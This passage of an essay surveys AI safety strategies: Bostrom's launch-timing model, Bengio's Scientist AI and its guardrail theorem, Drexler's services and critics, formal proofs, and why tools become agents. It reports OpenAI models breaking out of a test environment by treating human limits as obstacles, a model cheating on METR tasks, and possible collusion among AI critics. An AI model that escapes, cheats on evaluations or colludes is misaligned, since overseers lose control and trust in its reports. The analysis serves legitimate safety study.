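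Nobody can therefore show that controlled AI would provide "almost everything" a superintelligence would, partly because nobody knows what a superintelligence would provide. The argument requires only that controlled AI provide "much" of it, which seems likely for science with clear measures of success and for whatever work people have time to supervise. Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

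### What does waiting cost, and who pays?

Aguirre answers the remaining drawback by arguing that a delay only postpones the benefits of superintelligence, while a catastrophe destroys them. If people wait until it is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". But about 170,000 people die every day, so more than 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year delay without receiving any of those rewards.

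To compare the two sides, let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, and p₁ the chance if they build it after a delay. Let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, B the benefits lost through the delay, and R the expected loss from other dangers in the meantime, such as wars and pandemics. Delay pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × V > B + R.

In an invented example, V is 100 and a 20-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The delay forfeits benefits worth 2 and brings a 3% chance of losing everything in some other way, so R is 3. The left side is 15 and the right side is 5, so waiting is clearly worth it. If alignment research stalls and the chance falls only to 17%, the left side is 3 and waiting is no longer worth it, even though superintelligence is still very dangerous. At the low end of Dalrymple's estimate, a 5% risk, even a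 delay that removed all of the risk would only break even.

The result changes when the question is what is best for a particular person. Suppose the invented risks are the same, and a successful superintelligence would give everyone then alive another 1,000 years. If it arrives now, each person can expect an average of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 years. If it arrives in 20 years, a 20-year-old woman with, say, a 95% chance of surviving until then can expect 0.95 × 0.95 × 1,000, or about 900 years, plus the years she lives while waiting, so the delay is better for her. An 85-year-old man with a 2% chance of surviving another 20 years can expect only 0.02 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 19 years, plus perhaps six while waiting, so he would lose nearly all of the expected gain. With these numbers, anyone whose chance of surviving the next 20 years is below about 82% would be better off without the delay. Even in rich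 countries, that includes most people over 65.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this objection at length. He rejects the common comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once is better than never launching it when

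(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on defeating ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would drop to 33%.

Of course, people don't have to choose between now and never. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how long they should wait. Let p be the current chance of catastrophe, λ the fraction by which a year of safety research reduces it, and m a person's chance of dying in that year. If the life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count, one more year of waiting pays when

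λp > m(1 − p).

The left side is the catastrophe risk that the year removes, and the right side is the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have gone well. People should therefore launch once p has fallen to m/(λ + m). The table uses a λ of 10% and a starting risk of 50%. Both numbers are invented, as are all the yearly risks except the first, which corresponds to Bostrom's 40 years.

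| Whose interests count | Risk from waiting one more year | Launch once the AI risk has fallen to | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person today | 2.5% | 20% | About 9 years |
| A person of 85 | 10% | 50% | None |
| An average person, after medicine has cut death rates by 90% | 0.25% | 2.4% | About 29 years |
| Humanity, including all future generations | 0.1%, the chance that some other disaster ends it | 1% | About 37 years |

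For the average person, Bostrom's fuller calculation gives 9.4 years, close to the simple rule. People who adopt his standpoint and follow the rule would launch while there was still roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone would die, because each of them is going to die anyway.

Anyone who cares whether humanity continues will find that appalling, and the last row shows why. The death of one generation does not end humanity, so the relevant danger of waiting is the much smaller chance that some other disaster does. Bostrom sets this perspective aside in the paper, and cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be right from an impersonal point of view if they lower the risk of extinction. People alive today may share the concern. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end.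 Bostrom thinks that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't address people's wish that the world not end.

The results in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also depend on how much people value the distant future of their own lives. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in his basic model. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. But Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not be able to wait.

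In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He expects researchers to learn most during that pause because they could study the system itself. They could then launch sooner if it kept passing safety tests and later if it failed them. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is similar but longer. ControlAI would stop before there was any such system to study. Bostrom also warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or become a permanent ban. Astral Codex Ten adds that the longer people hold AI back, the more the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics grows relative to the danger from AI, so the delay should last decades, not centuries.

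A 20-year delay is therefore hard to justify by the self-interest of people now alive, unless the initial risk is high, they discount their later years, or they become much less likely to die while they wait. The benefits of limited systems matter most to the argument because they could meet this last condition. If controlled AI produced treatments that slowed ageing, the average person would move from the first row of the table to the third, and a wait of decades would become attractive. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could lengthen the best delay considerably, but he doubts that it would come quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks it more likely that AI just short of AGI would raise death rates at first, by helping people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, which would shorten the best delay.

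## Designs for capable AI without goals of its own

The plan to build controlled AI first depends on people being able to control it, and OpenAI's escaped models show how hard that is with systems trained in the usual way. Some researchers would therefore build AI differently. Bengio wants to train a system that only estimates what is true. The engineer Eric Drexler would divide the work among many AI services, each with a task that ends. Under a programme called guaranteed safe AI, a system could have any aims, provided somebody can prove that its effects stay within limits.

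### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal dates from February 2025, when Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that today's models pick up unintended goals in both main stages of training, first by learning to imitate human writing, which is full of human aims, and then by learning to produce answers that people reward. A Scientist AI would do neither, and people could use it to speed up research, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and eventually help build superintelligence more safely.

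In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat a system as an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and actions it can take. They work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. Their list resembles Aguirre's, with goals in place of generality. Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, few available actions and no goals. They count a system as having a goal if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A program trained to estimate whether a photo shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it acquires one if its training artificially gives cats double weight.

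In mid-2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a more technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which specifies the design closely enough to prove a theorem about it. The system has three stages. A query from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates what each one does. A user asks whether a certain series of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

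### From text to probabilities

The training text can be mostly the same as a chatbot's, but software first rewrites every item in one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results become statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. For example, a claim on a web page that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that the claim appeared on that page. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization.

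A chatbot trained on a million pages claiming that the Earth is flat would tend to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI's predictor would instead learn that many people say the Earth is flat, and it would have to find the best explanation for why they say so. Whenever a record contains a claim, one explanation the predictor must consider is that the claim is true. This trains it to judge claims that nobody has measured or proved.

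For the toxin query, suppose the predictor starts with odds of 1 to 5 that the steps work. A forum user boasts that they do, but if he would boast either way, the odds stay the same. A chemist's notebook also reports success, and the chemist is six times as likely to have written this if the steps work as if they don't. The odds rise to 6 to 5, a probability of about 55%, which is the answer in LawZero's example.

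This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. If P₀ is the starting distribution over possible theories of the world, and Dₙ is a dataset of n records, the correct answer to question y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

This result is called the posterior. Nobody can calculate it exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it. The training score J measures how far Q is from the posterior and reaches zero only if the two agree on every question. According to the 2025 proposal, a Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power because more computing brings Q closer to this single best solution.

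Another component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as that one of the ingredients breaks down when heated. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be trustworthy, because it only proposes statements and the predictor evaluates them. The statements also provide a line of reasoning that people can read.

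Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers do not depend on the effects they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because its data are poor.

### Training that ignores consequences

Honesty in this sense depends on how developers train the predictor. Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people see its answers, or for what somebody predicts or wants to happen then. This condition applies to the score, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which version to keep.

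In reinforcement learning, a model gives an answer, something happens as a result, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If users give higher ratings to flattering answers, the model learns to flatter. The Scientist AI's predictor, by contrast, is scored only on how well it explains a dataset that was complete before training began. Developers may later add observations of what its answers led to, but these become ordinary records in the dataset for a new training run.

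The rule would also forbid some ordinary commercial practices. A company that trains five versions of a model and releases the one its test users like best has selected for consequences, even if it never did so while training any of them.

Forecasts that affect their own accuracy show why this matters. LawZero imagines a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, makes sure of it. A published forecast can do the same without anyone cheating. Suppose a bank will fail with 95% probability if a respected system announces 95%, because depositors will panic. It will fail with 50% probability if the system announces 50%, and with 5% probability if it announces 5%. All three forecasts would be accurate. But if p is the announced probability, the average squared error of the forecast is

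p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 for the forecast of 50% and only 0.0475 for the other two. A system trained on how its published forecasts turn out would learn to avoid the middle one, and it would gain as much by ruining the bank as by saving it.

The Scientist AI's predictor instead learns to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced q. A forecast passes the test if this estimate equals q, and all three forecasts do. Ordinary software then chooses among them by a written rule, such as taking the least harmful. The choice still affects whether the bank fails, but people can read and change the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

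Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance formally by symmetry. Take any way σ of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all starting probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such swap. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike.

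The paper's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line, with the published predictions influencing which way it goes. The swap here exchanges left and right. If an invariant predictor pushes the marker to the right at −3, it must push equally hard to the left at +3. It can't steer the marker to +5, because that would require pushing right at both places. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. How much the definition protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which the paper does not analyse. According to the paper, outsiders would also find it hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the definition.

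### When the system refuses to answer

The predictor has estimated a 55% chance that the toxin recipe works, but the user has not seen this figure yet. The surrounding software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, first uses the predictor to estimate the probability of an outcome that the designers have listed as harmful, both if the system releases the figure and if it gives no answer.

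In LawZero's example, the chance of harm after release is 30%. Suppose it would be 5% otherwise. The guardrail compares the logarithms of the odds:

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.1.

Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about eight. If the designers set the threshold at 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by roughly 10%, the system withholds the answer and returns "noprediction". The system does answer someone who asks whether it will rain in Montreal, because that answer hardly affects the odds of harm.

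A threshold on odds works less well when the risk is already high. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 30% to 31% adds only about 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds, so it passes, even though it causes one more disaster for every 100 times the system gives such an answer. Small increases can also add up. One hundred answers that each raise the odds of a disaster by 9% together multiply the odds by about 5,500, from one in a million to about one in 180. Bengio and colleagues recognise this accumulation and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread over its answers. Their safety argument assumes that the total stays acceptable when the guardrail uses the exact posterior.

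### What the theorem proves

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops before reaching that point. An imperfect predictor could have the specific errors that let a disaster past the guardrail. The theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit the designers have chosen. The comparison is with a system that never answers. At every step t of training,

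P(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All possible predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their training score, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band.

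The proof is short. At any step, the dangerous fraction of a band is at most C_bad times its starting value, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is instead a trillion, the limit is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound.

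Everything therefore depends on whether the two numbers are small. The paper says nobody can compute either one directly in practice, but it gives reasons to expect both to be small.

The reason for a small R_shell is that a disaster would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Scientist AI that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to miss the danger in 100 of its messages to each of them, which makes 10,000 misses. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given miss, and the misses were independent, the dangerous fraction would be

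0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. If they are not, the figure could be very different. A predictor that generally underestimates the harm of emotional dependence would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in a million had this fault, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million. Neural networks often make related errors because they use the same internal features for many questions. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors can be much more common if the network can vary a lot in the directions that produce harmful errors without changing its score much.

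R_shell is also hard to investigate. Random, untrained networks almost never predict well enough to fall in the bands that matter for a useful predictor, so researchers can't just sample them and count the dangerous ones. The paper suggests training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

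C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm. Training could make dangerous predictors more common only by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards for other reasons. Critics of pure predictors have long suspected that planning is such a feature. It helps with many kinds of problems, so a network that learns to predict well may develop an internal planner with aims of its own that training never rewarded.

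Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either influence the system's stated reasoning, where people could find it, or stay hidden, which would require a sustained pattern of coordinated errors that worsens the training score. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it never puts into words, which is part of the known problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution, because people could trust the system whenever it expressed high confidence, even if it left some of its knowledge unstated.

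The paper also offers a weaker result that does not assume C_bad is small. As the predictor is given more compute, it approaches the posterior, so its safety approaches that of the posterior behind the same guardrail. Developers can infer little from this about how safe their predictor is at any given time.

### What the design leaves open

The theorem addresses hidden goals but doesn't cover harm from honest error or misuse. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior probability of harm will be low, and the guardrail will let the recipe through. People could also deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm, perhaps after removing the guardrail.

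There is no finished algorithm for the step that rewrites the training text. The paper specifies only what the step must achieve, and LawZero's descriptions differ slightly on what counts as a fact and what counts as a claim. Its plain-language account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas the technical paper treats scientific theories as claims made by scientists. Because the predictor treats every record as true, a false claim recorded as a measurement would distort its answers to many related questions.

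The predictor can also become part of an agent, much as Tallinn feared for Karnofsky's planner. A program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and carry out the best one. Bengio wants to build such an agent once the guardrail works. He believes the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent too, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), 80,000 Hours's summary of a podcast interview. The theorem paper leaves guarantees for the agent to future work.

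The guarantees may be harder to keep for an agent, because it searches for actions that score well. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. Somebody who asks about ten actions will probably never encounter this error. An agent that considers a million harmful shortcuts will find about 100 that the predictor rates as safe, and some of these may look like the fastest ways to reach its goal.

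Fornasiere and colleagues think two restrictions might be enough for public use. Users could ask only factual questions and could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Taken literally, the second restriction would exclude much of economics and politics, since people are agents. The system also does not seek out new information. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. The 2025 proposal expects that people could use its probabilities to design experiments, but a person would still have to decide that an experiment was worth doing.

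No published experiment shows whether a Scientist AI works. The theorem paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's list of research papers includes no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experimental paper on the list tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters rather than a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of the disturbances, called dropout, in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such clues to recognise that it is being trained. This supports LawZero's worry about current models.

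LawZero plans two kinds of tests, according to 80,000 Hours. It will train small predictors from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also adapt existing open models to the new objective. The second test would show sooner whether honesty improves without a loss of ability, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply, since an existing model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero had raised about $35 million when 80,000 Hours described these plans, while a predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions. In July 2026, *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA* (LawZero, 2026) announced a donation of computing for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

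### Many services instead of one agent

Scientist AI would still put an enormous range of knowledge into one predictor. Drexler doubts that general ability requires a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a limited task with limited resources and time, and may do it far better than any human.

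Translation is one of his examples. A good translator must know something about law, cooking, politics and much else, but the job ends when the text is translated. An AI can therefore have very broad knowledge without any broad aim.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. A child seems intelligent because it learns quickly, and a surgeon because she already knows how to operate. In people the two go together, since the person who learns a skill is the one who later uses it. A company can train software and then deploy a separate, fixed copy, so the service does not need to learn or change itself while it works.

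"Comprehensive" means that the services include building new services. Suppose researchers want a drug for a rare disease. One service reads the literature, another proposes compounds, and a third predicts how the body will absorb them, but no existing service predicts liver damage from this type of compound. A development service collects the data, trains and tests a model, and delivers it so the research can continue. Together, the services can do any task that somebody can specify and build a service for, though no single service can do them all.

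AI services can also do AI research. Some could design new models while others gathered data or ran tests, with people deciding what to build. Drexler regards this automation of research as the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. His design therefore keeps recursive self-improvement and drops only the idea of a single system that improves itself. Abilities could still rise faster than people can check them. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would forbid this kind of automation.

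Critics object that the services may together form an agent even if none of them is one. An oil company can pursue profit for a century, though its accounts clerks only process invoices and its geologists only read surveys. Similarly, if someone connected planning, purchasing and trading services in a loop and set it to increase a firm's market share, the combined system would continuously pursue that goal even though no single service had it.

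Drexler replies in the 2019 report that a group of rational agents does not in general behave like one rational agent. An economy, for example, has no plan of its own, even though it contains millions of people with plans. Services do not acquire a common goal merely by exchanging results, so somebody would have to supply one. This is a good answer to the claim that a collection of services must become an agent, but it does not address cases where somebody supplies the goal on purpose, as the owner of the market-share loop did.

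His later essays deal with that case. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he accepts that people will want AI to carry out large projects, and he divides the work into separate roles. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and other systems carry out its steps within set budgets while monitors watch the results. The arrangement as a whole pursues goals, so Drexler in effect grants part of the objection. But the goals and plans are in documents that people can read and amend, rather than hidden in the weights of one model.

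Having some AI systems critique plans that others propose works only if the critics report bad plans rather than cover for the planners. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Drexler argues that collusion is harder among many systems that differ in training, knowledge and roles and have few ways to communicate.

Differences among the critics matter more than their number. If five independent critics each miss a fatal flaw 20% of the time, all five miss it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Five copies of one model with the same blind spot would all miss it up to 20% of the time. A few companies build nearly all the strongest models, largely from the same text, so critics with independent blind spots may be scarce.

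### Proved limits

Both designs rely on arguments about what an AI is likely to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, calls for proofs instead. It describes systems that come with a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

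An insulin pump run by an AI shows how the parts fit together. The specification might say that the patient's blood sugar must not fall dangerously low on more than one day in a million. The world model consists of equations for how insulin, meals and exercise change blood sugar, with a range for everything that differs between patients. The proof has to show that

P(blood sugar falls too low today | pump, w) ≤ 0.000001

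for every patient w that the world model allows. Tests could cover a few thousand simulated patients, whereas the proof covers all of them.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small, simple program can check a finished one line by line. So people can let an AI they don't trust write the proof. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the program rejects the proof.

However, the proof is only as good as the equations and the specification. If the patient starts a medicine that strengthens insulin's effect and the equations leave it out, the patient may collapse even though the proof is correct. The specification can also be incomplete. A pump that never gave insulin would meet this specification while the patient's blood sugar rose to a deadly level.

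Researchers have already produced computer-checkable proofs about real software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a secure operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that this code does what its specification says, assuming that the hardware works correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years of work. It also shows that the code never writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, an error that attackers commonly exploit to break into systems.

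Such proofs could strengthen the barriers around an AI, because a model that escapes from its test environment often does so through a bug in ordinary software. A proof can rule out whole classes of bugs, but it can't prevent an employee from giving the model a password.

Formal proofs cannot yet establish how a neural network will behave. Programmers write ordinary code for a purpose, and a property like "never reads outside its own memory" has an exact meaning within the program. Claude also runs on ordinary code, and somebody could prove that this code never crashes. But Claude's answers depend on the numbers that training produced, so the proof would hold even if every answer were a lie. Nobody knows how to write "does not mislead its user" as a formula about those numbers.

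When researchers can state the property exactly, the obstacle to proving it is the network's size. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another plane is straight ahead, within a certain range, and approaching. Each network had 300 neurons that could be either on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. The method proved the properties without checking every combination, but the leading language models are many millions of times larger than these networks.

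Engineers can sometimes prove a system safe without proving anything about its neural network. In an insulin pump, a short conventional program could check each dose the AI proposes and block any above a safe maximum for the patient's current blood sugar. The proof would then have to cover only that program and the equations for blood sugar. This works for doses, speeds, temperatures and other quantities with a known safe range, but not for written advice on a hospital's ten-year plan, because nobody can set a safe maximum for text.

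## Why tools tend to be turned into agents

Bengio's predictor and Drexler's planning services both leave people to decide what to do with the results. Their owners could often get more done by removing that step, so a safe design may not stay in use for long. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of AGI. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools, by which he means AIs that only compute answers for people to act on, would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are worth more to their users because nobody has to approve each step, and they become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute, learn and try.

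### What approval costs

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a person who checks a trading program's decisions takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole. Approval therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If a coding agent needs an hour for a job of 60 steps and a programmer spends a minute approving each step, the job takes two hours, twice as long as without approval. An agent ten times as fast would need six minutes alone but 66 with the programmer, eleven times as long.

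People who approve a tool's decisions also contribute less over time. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, some as small as a misclick. People who stop making decisions also lose the skill to check them.

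Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is really one, and calls it a "secret agent". Google earns money when people use the service and presumably keeps testing changes that increase its use. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and their phones send data on the new traffic to Google.

The chat models that became popular from late 2022 could translate, program and explain the law, but they did nothing until somebody asked, which for a few years seemed to support Karnofsky. Then companies turned them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives the obvious reason that users want agents and investors are excited about them. In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

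METR, an organisation that tests how much AI can do by itself, measures the change by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) found steady exponential growth through 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, twice the figure for the best model two months earlier. But METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours.

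By June the measurements had become even less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that METR could not give a reliable estimate of its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the estimate would probably have been uncertain even if the model had not cheated.

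Commercial use grew as well. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of projects that showed activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

People also approve fewer actions themselves as they get used to an agent. In earlier Anthropic data, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The programmer Simon Willison doubts that this makes agents much less safe, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. He prefers software that vets the actions automatically, though he points out that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases. But long unsupervised runs remain unusual.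 In January 2026 the median stretch of work between user messages lasted 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes.

Karnofsky was right that developers could build a general-purpose tool, which many of his critics had doubted. Tools were the default for a while, and he wrongly expected them to remain so. Developers then turned them into agents, as the economic argument predicted, and no AI had to trick anyone into doing it.

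### Choosing what to learn

Gwern considers his argument about intelligence the more important one. It begins with a short proof that, given enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and do whatever a tool would do, and it does better than the tool if acting helps.

The proof allows the two to be equally good, so Gwern adds reasons to expect a gap. One is that some data are far more informative than others. Imagine engineers who want to know, to within one degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a new alloy fails. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs a thousand or more of them. A program that chooses each temperature can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, to reach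 an error of ε, the number of tests grows roughly with

1/ε for random tests, but only log(1/ε) for chosen ones.

AlphaGo is his example of a system that improved by trying things. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because self-play produced positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to strategies so foolish that no player in the collection tried them.

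However, Gwern defines action broadly. His list includes attention (the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input) and the choice of how long to work on a question. Nearly every language model uses attention, and one that also chooses how long to work before printing an answer is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. AlphaGo's moves against itself affected nothing outside the computer. These examples show that a good tool has to make many internal choices, but not that it needs a bank account or an internet connection.

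The alloy is a better test because somebody has to heat real metal. But a tool could print "try 750 degrees next" and wait for an engineer to do it. It would need the same ten tests as an agent and lose only time. To that extent, the argument about intelligence reduces to the economic one. The loss is greater for a skill that takes millions of attempts, such as gripping objects with a robot arm, because nobody could carry out all those suggestions by hand. Bengio's Scientist AI gives up more than this tool does, since it would not look for informative experiments at all.

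The evidence from language models is mixed. They became general by predicting text that people had chosen for them, which one would not expect from Gwern's argument. Reinforcement learning came later and is very inefficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model practising long chains of reasoning gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas a model that predicts text gets a correction at every token. Companies still use reinforcement learning because text rarely records the hundreds of small decisions in a long piece of work. Gwern similarly calls it a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

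### When the best plan is to hand over control

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent, in which the tool itself recommends the change. An owner asks a planner for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the planner, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the planner gets smarter.

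An honest planner can still recommend that it be given control. If the owner of an office building asks how to cut the heating bill, the planner might report that a new timetable for the boiler would save 12%, and that letting the planner adjust the boiler every minute would save 20%. Karnofsky's tool ranks minute-by-minute control first because it is better by the owner's measure. Armstrong adds that a plan might give the planner control without including that as an explicit step, for example by arranging matters so that people always consult the planner and do what it advises.

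One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Someone replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the planner does, and the plan can still contain an agent. The objection works if the order also covers the plan's effects, but then the owner has to say which effects are acceptable, and that is the hard part. Armstrong said that his argument was certain only for a toy example, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

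So far people have turned tools into agents without needing such advice. Another commenter under *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency bit by bit when each addition looks sensible by itself. That gradual process describes the years after 2022 better than Armstrong's scenario does. His argument may matter more in future, when companies ask AI systems how to reorganise their work.

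### Persistence and wanting

Soares thinks that being good at long tasks is more or less the same thing as behaving as if one wants things. He made this claim when language models were still poor at long tasks, in reply to people who had concluded from the models' passivity that AI would not want anything. Long projects keep going wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. An agent organising a conference may find that the venue has cancelled, the main speaker is ill and the hotel has doubled its prices. It succeeds only if it returns to the same goal after each setback, and anyone watching would say that it wants the conference to take place. Soares uses "wants" only to describe this behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or how the system works inside.

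This becomes dangerous when the setback is a limit people have set on the agent. If the organisers freeze its budget, the agent has another obstacle to holding the conference. A safe agent has to solve problems such as a cancelled venue but accept limits such as a refusal by its owner. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they treated a limit that people had set as a problem to solve.

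To explain that incident, Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a current model that talks to users, and apologises for disobeying them, doesn't control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. His evidence is the break-in and his own use of two models, not an experiment. If he is right, developers can't rely on a model's promise to respect a limit, even when nothing in the conversation suggests a lie.

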